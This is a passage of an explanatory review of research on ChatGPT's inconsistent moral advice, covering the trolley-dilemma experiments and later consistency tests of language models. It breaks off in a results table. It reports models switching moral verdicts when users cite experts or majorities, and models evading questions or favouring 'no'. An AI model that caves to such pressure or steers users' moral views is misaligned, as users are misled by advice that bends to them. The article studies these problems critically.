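# ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice and its influence on users' judgments

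## What did the 2023 study do, and what did it find?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, and it gives moral advice when asked. Two weeks after the release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, three researchers in Germany and Denmark, asked it the same moral question in several wordings and got opposite answers. They then showed the answers to people who had to judge a moral dilemma. Their paper, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), reported that participants' judgments shifted toward the position taken in the answer they read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most participants believed they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

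### The trolley dilemma and the hope for a steadier judge

The researchers used the trolley dilemma, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by sacrificing one other person. In the switch version, they can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, they can push a large stranger off a bridge onto the rails, which would stop the trolley but kill him.

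A utilitarian judgment favours the outcome with the most overall good, so it supports both diverting the trolley and pushing the stranger, because each saves five people and kills one. A deontological judgment follows moral rules or duties, such as the rule against using a person as a means. That rule forbids pushing the stranger, because the stranger's body is what stops the trolley. The deontological judgment is less clear for the switch, because the one death is a side effect and the five would survive even if the side track were empty. A strict rule against killing would still forbid pulling the lever.

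Most people accept the switch more readily than the push. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, found this order in every country they covered. On average, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice in the switch version and 51 percent in the push version. Krügel and colleagues cite this survey for the statement that most people disfavour pushing the stranger, but the 51 percent figure does not really support it. The sample may explain the mismatch, since the participants were volunteers who came to a popular website, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. Most participants rejected the push in samples from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of that participant pool, found that, depending on the sample,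 73 to 92 percent said yes to the switch and 19 to 34 percent said yes to the push.

People can also reach contradictory verdicts on such cases when the descriptions differ in morally irrelevant ways, and some philosophers had hoped that software without emotions could help. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, described a program that would take the user's own values, gather the relevant facts and recommend an action. It would be dispassionate and consistent, and they define consistency as returning the same output given the same moral criteria, the same relevant facts and the same kind of request.

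Krügel and colleagues take their statement of this hope from Lara and Deckers (2019), *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. Lara and Deckers describe the idea of a machine that always decides impartially and without emotional influence, but they reject the notion that people should obey one. They propose a program that questions its users, as Socrates did, and leaves the verdict to them. An experiment on a chatbot that gives verdicts has little bearing on that proposal.

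### Six answers to one question

On 14 December 2022, the researchers asked ChatGPT the same moral question in different wordings, one of which was "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" They started a new conversation for each prompt so that earlier exchanges could not influence the reply. *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, their January 2023 preprint, reports that the first answer favoured the sacrifice and that the answers to the rephrased questions fell "randomly" on one side or the other. The researchers kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against, and judged the arguments in them well phrased but not particularly deep.

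One pair of opposite answers is enough to show that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent, but not how often. The researchers don't report how many prompts they tried or how the answers divided, and they chose the even split of three and three for the experiment. A chatbot that favoured the sacrifice nine times in ten would eventually have given the same six answers if asked repeatedly. Ostermaier therefore went further than his data when he told the University of Southern Denmark's magazine that users could just as well toss a coin, as Jørgensen (2023) reported in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*. The publisher's press release, which the science news service Scimex carried as *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, has the same weakness because it treats the opposite answers as a sign that ChatGPT leans towards neither side.

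The cause of the contradictions is also unclear. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), attributed them to wording, because a language model continues a text with words that are plausible in context, and a small change in the prompt can lead to the opposite answer. But chatbots also usually choose words partly at random, so even identical prompts can produce different replies. The researchers changed the wording from prompt to prompt, so their six answers are not enough to distinguish the two causes. Distinguishing them would require repeating each exact prompt many times, which later tests of newer models have tried.

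### The experiment

One week later, on 21 December, the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents through an online panel. The task took about five minutes and paid $1.25. Participants each read one version of the dilemma and a screenshot of an exchange in which someone asks about sacrificing one life to save five and receives an answer. They then judged whether the sacrifice was right.

The study randomly assigned each participant to one of 24 conditions. These varied the dilemma (switch or bridge), whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice, which of three texts gave that advice, and what participants were told about its source. Half of the conditions attributed the advice to ChatGPT, introduced as "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a ..." The other half attributed it to a "moral advisor" and did not mention ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT wrote all six texts,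 this comparison isolates the effect of the source label. It does not show whether a human adviser would have written something more persuasive.

Afterwards, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and what the advice had been. The analysis included only the 767 people (41 percent) who got both right. That leaves an average of 96 people for each combination of dilemma, direction and label, and 32 for each single condition.

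The clearest results come from the bridge version. The article plots the approval rates in a figure and prints only test statistics, but the authors have since put numbers on them:

| Source label (bridge version) | Approved after advice for the sacrifice | Approved after advice against it | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

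The advice effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the approval rate for an act among people advised for it and the rate among people advised against it. With ChatGPT named as the adviser, the rates were 63% and 25%, an effect of 38 points. That is a large effect for a few sentences of text on a question of life and death, and it meant that a majority approved of the act in one group but not in the other. Chance is a poor explanation, since the z value (the effect divided by its standard error) was 5.37 for ChatGPT and 9.94 for the moral advisor, and anything beyond about 2 counts as statistically significant.

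Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as "almost the same" under both labels, but it was 17 points, or nearly a third, smaller when people knew that the advice came from a chatbot. The test of this difference gave p = 0.054, just above the customary threshold of 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nineteen if the label had no influence. This is weak evidence that the label changed the effect, but it provides no evidence that the effect was the same under both labels.

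Dividing each effect by its z value gives a standard error of about 7 points for ChatGPT and 5.5 for the moral advisor, and therefore about 9 for the difference between them. The results are compatible with the ChatGPT label making no difference and also with it reducing the advice's influence by about 35 points. The experiment does show that many people followed the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Disclosure may well have reduced the advice's influence, but it did not eliminate it.

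The advice also influenced judgments in the switch version (z = 3.76 when attributed to ChatGPT, z = 3.74 when attributed to the moral advisor), and the attribution made no detectable difference (p = 0.622). The article gives no percentages for this version, but given the group sizes, these z values correspond to effects of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, smaller than in the bridge version. This fits Ostermaier's interview with Jørgensen, in which he said the influence was larger for the bridge and guessed that people rely on advice more when they are unsure what to do.

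### Did people notice?

After the judgment came a question about a world without the advice: would the participant have judged the same? Eighty percent said yes.

That figure alone proves little, because most of these people may have been right. Suppose that 44 percent would have approved of pushing the stranger without advice. ChatGPT's texts then needed to change the minds of only 19 people in every 100 to raise approval to the observed 63 percent in one group and lower it to 25 percent in the other. The remaining 81 could truthfully say that they would have judged the same.

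To argue for a blind spot, the researchers used each reply to infer the judgment a participant would have made without the advice. A yes meant the same judgment, and a no meant the opposite one. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, those who read advice for the sacrifice and those who read advice against it should have held much the same views beforehand. If people could recognise the influence and subtract it, the hypothetical judgments of the two groups would therefore match. Instead, these judgments still followed the advice in all four combinations of dilemma and label (p < 0.01 for each), and in three of the four, the gap between the groups was not detectably smaller than it was for their actual judgments. The exception was the bridge version with a moral advisor, where people discounted some of the influence. So although a fifth of the participants said they would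 have judged differently without the advice, on the whole they were not the people it had influenced.

Participants thought the advice swayed others more than themselves. Only 67 percent thought that the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the others. At most half of a group can be above its median, so many of them overestimated themselves. Such overconfidence would help explain why they overlooked the influence of the advice.

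It is harder to say how much unawareness the test reveals. In a figure caption, Krügel and colleagues call the influence "subconscious", which is a strong claim to base on answers to a survey question. People who have just committed to a judgment have some reason to stand by it, and may prefer to say they would have thought so anyway. People whom an argument has convinced may also find it hard to recover their earlier view, since the conclusion now seems obvious. Either tendency would produce the same pattern. The evidence supports roughly the more cautious claim in the press release, that participants may have underestimated the influence.

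### What the design can and cannot show

The study has weaknesses, but random assignment is a major strength. In the full sample, when groups differ only in the text they read, any difference in their judgments must be due to that text or to chance, and the z values make chance unlikely.

The study had no control group that judged the dilemma without reading advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, pointed this out and added such a group in Japan. Without one, the study can't show how much of the 38-point effect on the bridge dilemma came from advice for the sacrifice and how much from advice against it. If Americans in an online panel resemble the Mechanical Turk samples, 19 to 34 percent of them would have approved of pushing a man off the bridge without any advice. Advice against the sacrifice, which left approval at 25 percent,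 would then have had almost no effect, and advice in favour would have added between 29 and 44 points. If they resemble the volunteers of Awad and colleagues, 51 percent of whom approved, advice against would have lowered approval by 26 points and advice in favour would have raised it by 12.

The loss of 59 percent of the participants is more troubling. Krügel and colleagues excluded people who failed the comprehension questions, which came after the advice and the judgment. Either of these may have affected who passed, so the people who remained in the two groups may no longer be comparable. The 

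exclusion rule was sensible, since a person who never took in the advice cannot show what the advice does. The researchers also preregistered it, meaning that they put it on public record before collecting the data, so they could not have chosen it to suit the results.

An invented example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose the advice has no effect, and 40 of every 100 people in each group approve of pushing. Suppose also that people remember advice better when they agree with it, so that 60 percent of those who agree pass the questions and only 30 percent of those who disagree do. Among people advised for the sacrifice, 24 approvers and 18 disapprovers remain, an approval rate of 57 percent. Among those advised against it, 12 approvers and 36 disapprovers remain, a rate of 25 percent. The advice would appear to have a 32-point effect, and the sample would have shrunk to 45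 percent of its original size.

Nobody has shown that memory failed so unevenly between the groups in December 2022, and such a difference is unlikely to explain the whole result. A simple way to avoid this bias is to compare all 1,851 people in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. The article does not report that comparison, which would probably understate the effect on attentive readers.

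Participants also read a finished exchange that someone else had started, and could not object or ask again. A real conversation might make the advice more persuasive, because the chatbot can respond to a user's particular doubts. It might also expose the inconsistency, if the user happened to rephrase the question and got the opposite answer. In their preprint, the researchers thought it unwise to count on users discovering the inconsistency this way. The choice was also hypothetical, and a wrong answer had no consequences. When the result will affect someone they know, people may hold more firmly to their own judgments or rely even more on advice, and an online survey about a trolley dilemma cannot determine which.

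### Does bad advice corrupt if nobody knows the right answer?

According to the journal article's abstract, ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves its users' moral judgment." The preprint used the milder phrase "threatens to corrupt", which remains in the published article's discussion section. The stronger claim needs a standard for deciding that users' judgments got worse, and the trolley dilemma is an odd source for one because philosophers have disagreed about it for half a century.

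If ChatGPT gives each kind of advice half of the time, approval of pushing averages 44 percent under either label. If about a quarter of people would have approved without advice, this random advice raises approval, which brings more people to the correct answer if pushing is right and leads people astray if it is wrong. If 51 percent would have approved without advice, the random advice lowers approval and the effects are reversed. The data don't show which unaided rate is correct or whether pushing is right.

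A better defence of the word does not depend on which answer is correct. Krügel and colleagues treat consistency as an uncontroversial requirement, and one can accept that without taking a side on the trolley problem. Two people with the same values, facing the same choice, reached opposite judgments because they had read different texts, although the moral question was the same. Judgments that depend on such an accident are less well founded than judgments that do not, whichever happens to be true. This complaint is fair but weaker than it sounds, because accidents of wording and mood already influence unaided judgment. The experiment measured each person once, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made judgments more arbitrary or only replaced one source of arbitrariness with another.

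The philosopher John Holbo raised a different objection in *Trolley Problems and AI* (2023). He was mocking a news article about the study, but his point also applies to the study itself. People can check whether a moral claim makes sense, and if it does, they may believe it for that reason, even if a mindless program produced it. In the comments, he added that he would agree with ChatGPT about the switch simply because the answer sounds right to him, which would hardly show that ChatGPT had influenced him.

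That last remark cannot explain the gap between the two groups, because random assignment should have made people who already agreed with the advice equally common in both. His main point still holds. People are supposed to change their moral judgments when they hear a good argument, and there are respectable arguments on both sides of the bridge dilemma. It would count against the participants if they followed the verdict without weighing the reasons, but each of the six texts gave both a verdict and reasons, so it is impossible to tell from their answers which they followed.

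## Do chatbots still contradict themselves on moral questions?

ChatGPT no longer contradicts itself on the trolley dilemma as it did in December 2022. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, report that it now recognises the dilemma reliably and advises neither for nor against the sacrifice. They mention this in passing and give no test results, but the claim is plausible because the dilemma is famous and developers can train a chatbot to stay neutral on it.

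We can infer little from that neutrality about the advice people actually seek. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud, or whether to move a parent into a care home, describes the situation without calling it a dilemma, and the chatbot may not treat it as one. Krügel and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that a chatbot would be fairly useless if it declined to answer whenever a decision had a moral side. The neutrality also depends on how the user asks. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl named the trolley problem to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether to pull the lever. GPT-4o took a side in 72 percent of 1,000 replies.

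A chatbot can contradict itself in three ways:

- **The user rewords the question.** In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a user on an important call asks whether to leave it to help a roommate, and the answer is no. Asked whether to stay on the call instead, the model also answers no.
- **The user repeats the question.** Two people send the same words, and one gets a yes and the other a no.
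- **The user pushes back.** The chatbot calls an act wrong, the user replies that most people disagree, and the chatbot now calls it acceptable.

### When the wording changes

The most extreme failure comes from a small, old model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave Meta's Llama 2 7B 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. When they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences about whom to spare almost entirely reversed. Its answers probably didn't reflect a moral view in the first place.

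Larger models have subtler biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with human participants, starting with 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. That preference can be consistent, since many deontologists hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But it also appeared where one option simply helped others. According to 404 Media, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, while people chose it about half the time in both cases.

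The models' preference for the word "no" is harder to defend. Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers who is at fault, and asked both whether it was wrong to do something and whether it was wrong not to do it. According to 404 Media, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The preference probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, while the version without that training did not.

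In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum and had another model rewrite them without changing the conflict. Four models then judged who was at fault. On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the stories unchanged and varied the instructions. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed for two of the models and for all four (the other two were DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B).

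| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.3% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Remarks meant to sway the verdict | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict, instead of after | 21.0% | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Free answer, without set categories | 47.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% |

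Trivial edits probably have a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat it as noise because it is no larger than the disagreement between identical runs. The top row measures that disagreement as the share of dilemmas where any of three runs differed. Two runs picked at random would disagree in only about 5.5 percent of cases. Retelling the story in the third person had a much larger effect, changing 27.3 percent of verdicts.

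The last row calls for more caution because another model had to sort the free answers into categories, and two human annotators who checked a sample agreed on only 66 percent of it. Some of the 55 percent is therefore sorting error. Still, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in 9.2 percent when they could answer freely. Ordinary users mostly ask in the free form, so a test with fixed categories may misrepresent the advice they receive.

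When a model had blamed only the other party, 8.9 percent of its verdicts changed after a rewrite, compared with 50.6 percent when it had blamed everyone. Models trained to reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, in 19.4 percent of cases across o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B.

Even unrelated text can change a model's moral judgments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short passages, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. In scenarios where the right choice was clear, unpleasant passages cut the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the rule-following act by more than 30 percentage points on average. The effects on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B were mostly smaller. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, showed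 no significant shift when it judged other people's conduct, so the 30-point drop is weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

### When the question stays the same

The six answers of December 2022 could not show whether ChatGPT's advice varied because of the wording or by chance. Pfeffer and colleagues sent each prompt 1,000 times to measure how much the answers varied by chance alone. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5 percent of the time and no 30.7 percent, and otherwise evaded the question or refused to answer. Two users who sent that prompt would have received opposite answers about one time in four. GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing the stranger off the bridge.

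Verdicts vary much less by chance in other tests. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1 percent of the Reddit dilemmas. DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four models in that study, did so on 86.6 percent. A user who asks twice in the same words will usually get the same verdict, so the model will seem consistent even if another wording would have produced the opposite verdict.

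Repeating a question within one session can also miss slower changes. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) sent the lever prompt to the same dated version of GPT-4o on 5 March and again on 14 March 2026. The share of yes answers fell from 30 to 14 percent. He suspects OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model, but he could not check.

### When the user pushes back

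Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and several from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 families. They collected 972,000 responses to factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers, after adding a claim that experts or most people favoured one of them. The claims included no reasons. When strongly worded claims contradicted a model's original moral answer, the models switched about 37 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o switched in 13 to 15 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 62 to 68 percent.

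Kim and Flanigan also found that, on factual questions, the models gave way more often when pushed toward the correct answer (40 percent) than toward the wrong one (32 percent). On moral questions, they gave way equally often whether or not they were pushed toward the answer that the benchmark counts as right. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad.

Their data give weak support for that conclusion. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark 50.3 percent of the time, about as often as random guesses would. If the benchmark's labels are unrelated to a model's own answers, they sort those answers into "right" and "wrong" at random, and the model should change both kinds equally often under pressure, whatever its abilities. GPT-4o's low score could also mean that the two-option format distorted the questions.

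Bare appeals to authority or popularity change many verdicts, and this finding does not depend on the labels. Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised the rate at which it gave up "right" answers from 13 to 34 percent, while telling it to judge independently of what others think lowered the rate to under 4 percent. Kim and Flanigan warn that the two-option format may inflate these rates. They also put the pressure in the question itself and did not test arguments over several turns, so the figures are only a rough guide to what happens when a user objects.

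### When the company changes the model

An update to ChatGPT may change the moral advice it gives. Pfeffer and colleagues compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering and released four months later. Approval of pulling the lever rose from 41.5 to 99.2 percent, and approval of pushing the stranger rose from 0 to 40.1 percent. They concluded that ChatGPT's advice had become decidedly more utilitarian.

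Himmelreich repeated the test with four OpenAI models and several wordings, and only half of this conclusion held up. GPT-4o rarely said yes to the original lever prompt because it mostly refused or gave no clear answer. It said yes 100 percent of the time when he described the scenario instead of naming it, and 99 percent of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible" instead of "Should I pull the lever?" So on the switch version, the newer model was more willing to answer, but its moral leaning was much the same.

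The models do lean differently on the bridge version, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the wording. Given a full description, GPT-4o never approved of the push, while the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 approved in 71 and 43 percent of replies. But o3 approved in only 9 percent when asked whether pushing was permissible.

### What is known about the newest models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most recent test. It covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. In 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas, Huang asked the models both whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. A consistent model that says yes to one question should say no to the other.

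The answer format biased every model to some degree. On a scale where −1 means always rejecting both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. Most of this bias came from favoring the word "no", and the rest from favoring the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, it favored the affirmative verdict whichever course of action that verdict endorsed (+0.42, where +1 is the maximum). Reasoning reduced many of these biases but did not remove them all. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting came close to having none.

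Huang also let the models answer in their own words. The models chose one course of action in 97.5 percent of responses, so current models will take sides on moral dilemmas when asked to decide. Their choices agreed closely with their ratings on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). This suggests that the models have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas and that yes/no questions distort those leanings.

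That is the best evidence that newer chatbots give more consistent moral advice, but it is narrow. Huang never changed the stories, many of which were probably in the models' training data, and did not test the models under user pressure. There appear to be no published tests of how narrative perspective or user pressure affects these ten models, and no moral consistency tests at all of the even newer models in use by December 2026.

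A model that passes one consistency test may still fail another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained to keep the same verdict when the order of presentation changed. The training worked, but when the model was given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it still agreed with the narrator in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before the training.

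### Are people any steadier?

Human judgments also change for poor reasons. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, although critics question the validity of such experiments. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) asked people for the same moral judgments more than once and found changes that were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons.

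In the best direct comparison, by Cheung and colleagues, rewording shifted the models' answers at least twice as much as people's. The human figure of 4.6 points may still make people look more consistent than they are. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing groups who read different wordings cannot by itself show the extent of such effects. If 15 people in 100 would switch from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, the groups would differ by only 5 points, although 25 people would change their verdict. The 24.3 percent of verdicts that changed with the point of view includes changes in both directions, so it should not be compared with the human figure of 4.6 points.

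Even if people were just as inconsistent, a chatbot's bias toward answering "no" would affect more people, because it reaches everyone who phrases a question the same way. One person's quirks affect only the few who ask that person for advice, and friends with other quirks may offset them. Chatbots that were only as consistent as people would still disappoint those who hoped software would do better.

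Some changes of verdict are also justified. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had narrators add that they had reacted this way before. That detail is relevant to blame, and both researchers accept that a model may reasonably respond to it. A change of narrator can also justify a different verdict, since a neutral account deserves more trust than one from someone involved in the quarrel. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that models contradict their own earlier answers even when told to keep to one ethical stance, but its questions varied the moral tensions slightly, so some of the differences may be correct. Himmelreich got answers from GPT-4o-mini that pushing the stranger was permissible, but almost never that he should do it. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, because an act can be permissible without being what one ought to do.

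This defence has limits. In one of the Reddit dilemmas, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, although his actions were the same. The defence fails entirely when only the option labels change, or when a model is asked whether it opposes a plan instead of whether it approves, because neither change adds a fact about the case.

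## Have later experiments confirmed the influence, and does it last?

Researchers in Japan, Germany, Hong Kong and the United States have since confirmed that a chatbot's moral advice can change people's judgments. The effects were often smaller than in the 2023 study, and that study's largest effect, on judgments about pushing the stranger off the bridge, did not appear in Japan. In two experiments the shifts lasted two weeks, but researchers had built those chatbots to persuade the participants.

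### Japan: an effect on the switch, none on the bridge

Ikeda stayed closest to the original design. In January 2024, 111 people in Japan judged both versions of the trolley dilemma without advice. Of these, 50.5 percent approved of pulling the lever and 22.5 percent approved of pushing the stranger. Three weeks later, 1,814 other people each judged one version after reading advice written by GPT-4 and labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or an expert. Eight students had rated the texts beforehand so that the advice on each side would be about equally persuasive.

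In the switch version, judgments followed the advice in both directions and under both labels. In the bridge version, the four advised groups and the control group did not differ detectably (p = 0.306). Ikeda plots the advised groups' approval rates but doesn't give the numbers, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from the test statistics. With about 113 people per group and both labels taken together, the effect of the advice must have been between 16 and 29 percentage points in the switch version and no more than about 10 in the bridge version. These effects are too far below the American figures of 38 and 55 points for a small sample to explain the difference.

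The no-advice control group is the weaker part of the study. Its members answered 34 questions in one survey, while the advised participants responded to only one case each in another, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two surveys. The comparison between advice for and advice against does not have these problems.

Ikeda also tested two choices outside the trolley dilemma. The first was between 90,000 yen at once and 100,000 yen in a year. People followed an expert's advice whether it was to take the money at once or to wait, but they followed ChatGPT's only when it recommended waiting. The second choice was between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, 21.6 percent chose the man. Advice to choose him raised that share, but advice to choose her had little effect, perhaps because most people already preferred her.

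### Germany: rules persuaded, outcomes did not

Wolff's doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), reports four experiments. In the first, 1,168 people, most of them students, judged nine dilemmas. A control group received no advice, while the others read two or three sentences of advice by ChatGPT, which they believed came from either an AI or a human moral expert. Wolff excluded one dilemma from the analysis because nearly everyone answered it the same way.

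Advice for the deontological option raised the odds of choosing it by 75 percent when labeled as coming from an AI and by 78 percent when labeled as coming from a human. For a typical participant and dilemma, that is a rise in probability from about 42 to 56 percent. Participants given utilitarian advice chose almost exactly as the control group did.

The overall influence was modest. Participants' choices matched the AI's advice 54.8 percent of the time, but Wolff assigned the direction of the advice at random, so people who ignored it would still have matched it about half the time. The result means that participants were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the AI advised for it than when it advised against it.

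The contrast between rules and outcomes is less secure than it looks. It depends entirely on where the control group happened to start, because the two kinds of advice can only be told apart by their distance from that group. Also, two of the eight remaining dilemmas were not moral ones (one was about taking a train or a bus), so it is unclear what a "deontological" answer to them would be.

### Why do the bridge results disagree?

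Wolff did not include the bridge version, so the direct conflict is between the Japanese and American results. The effect of the advice can be measured without a control group, so Ikeda cannot be right that only the control group revealed the difference. If the advice had worked in Japan as it did in America, people advised for and against the push would have differed by tens of points, whatever the control group answered.

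Japanese attitudes to AI are not the answer either, since the expert's advice failed on the bridge too.

The exclusion rule is a more likely explanation for the gap. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 41 percent of participants who remembered the advice and its source, whereas Ikeda analysed everyone. If only 41 percent of the Japanese participants had paid attention to the advice and the rest had ignored it, an effect of 38 points would have shrunk to about 16, and one of 55 points to about 23. That would explain much of the gap, but not all. However, inattention should also have shrunk the switch effect, which was about as large in Japan as in the United States.

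Ikeda suggests a cultural explanation, that Japanese participants may be especially hard to argue out of their revulsion at pushing someone. Their starting point of 22.5 percent was within the range of the American samples from Mechanical Turk, but they might still have been less willing to move from it.

The advice itself also differed. In the example Ikeda prints, sacrificing a few people is "occasionally deemed acceptable", which is weak support for pushing a man to his death. Wolff also had ChatGPT phrase its advice as tentative suggestions. Utilitarian advice may also have failed because, as Wolff suggests, giving reasons draws attention to the harm. That explanation fits his results but not the American ones, where the texts also gave reasons and many people came to approve of the push.

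Krügel and colleagues found the bridge effect again in 2025, so it was probably not a fluke. The most likely explanations are therefore the population and the wording. To separate them, researchers would have to give people in both countries the same texts in translation.

### Everyday choices, rival advisers and second thoughts

Wolff's second experiment may be more relevant to ordinary use because its dilemmas were more common than the bridge one. It had 754 participants and used 20 everyday conflicts between helping someone and acting in one's own interest, and here advice shifted choices in both directions. For a typical participant and dilemma, the chance of a selfish choice was about 37 percent without advice, 31 percent after altruistic advice labeled as AI, and 50 percent after selfish advice labeled as AI. When the advice was labeled as human, the figures were 27 and 46 percent.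 The gap between the two kinds of advice was 19 or 20 points under either label.

The effect of the AI's altruistic advice is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.062) when people who had taken part twice were excluded. In one situation, where the person in need was a stranger, altruistic advice persuaded more people when it was labeled as coming from a human than when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

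In the third experiment, 361 people received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two advisers agreed, participants usually followed the advice, and it influenced them more than a single adviser's had in the earlier experiments. When the advisers disagreed, participants sided with each about equally often. They tended to choose the adviser they found more helpful, and they preferred the human more when that person resembled them demographically.

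In Wolff's fourth experiment, people made a decision before receiving advice. Many reversed it when the advice opposed it, especially if they had made a utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma. This design improves on the 2023 study because it records the first answer, so participants don't have to guess what they would have thought without the advice. However, asking the same question again after giving advice hints that a change is welcome.

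### Two weeks after talking to a chatbot

All of these participants read finished texts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead had participants discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One chatbot reasoned from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian principles.

When someone stops approving of the push, a single trolley question cannot show whether they care more about the rule against killing or less about the five lives. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that combines two kinds of dilemma. In ten incongruent dilemmas, the harmful act brings the greater overall good, so only a rule counts against it. In ten congruent ones, a similar act brings too little benefit to outweigh the harm, so rules and outcomes both count against it.

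The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U and, when outcomes do not settle the matter, rejects the harm on principle with probability D. If I is the share of incongruent dilemmas in which the person rejects the harm, and C the share of congruent ones, then:

- I = (1 − U) × D
- C = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first from the second gives U = C − I, and then D = I / (1 − U). Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas and four of the ten incongruent ones has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5, and a deontological score of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The two scores can vary separately, so a person can score high on both.

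In the first experiment, 124 participants judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The table gives their average scores, converted to a common scale where one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
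| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

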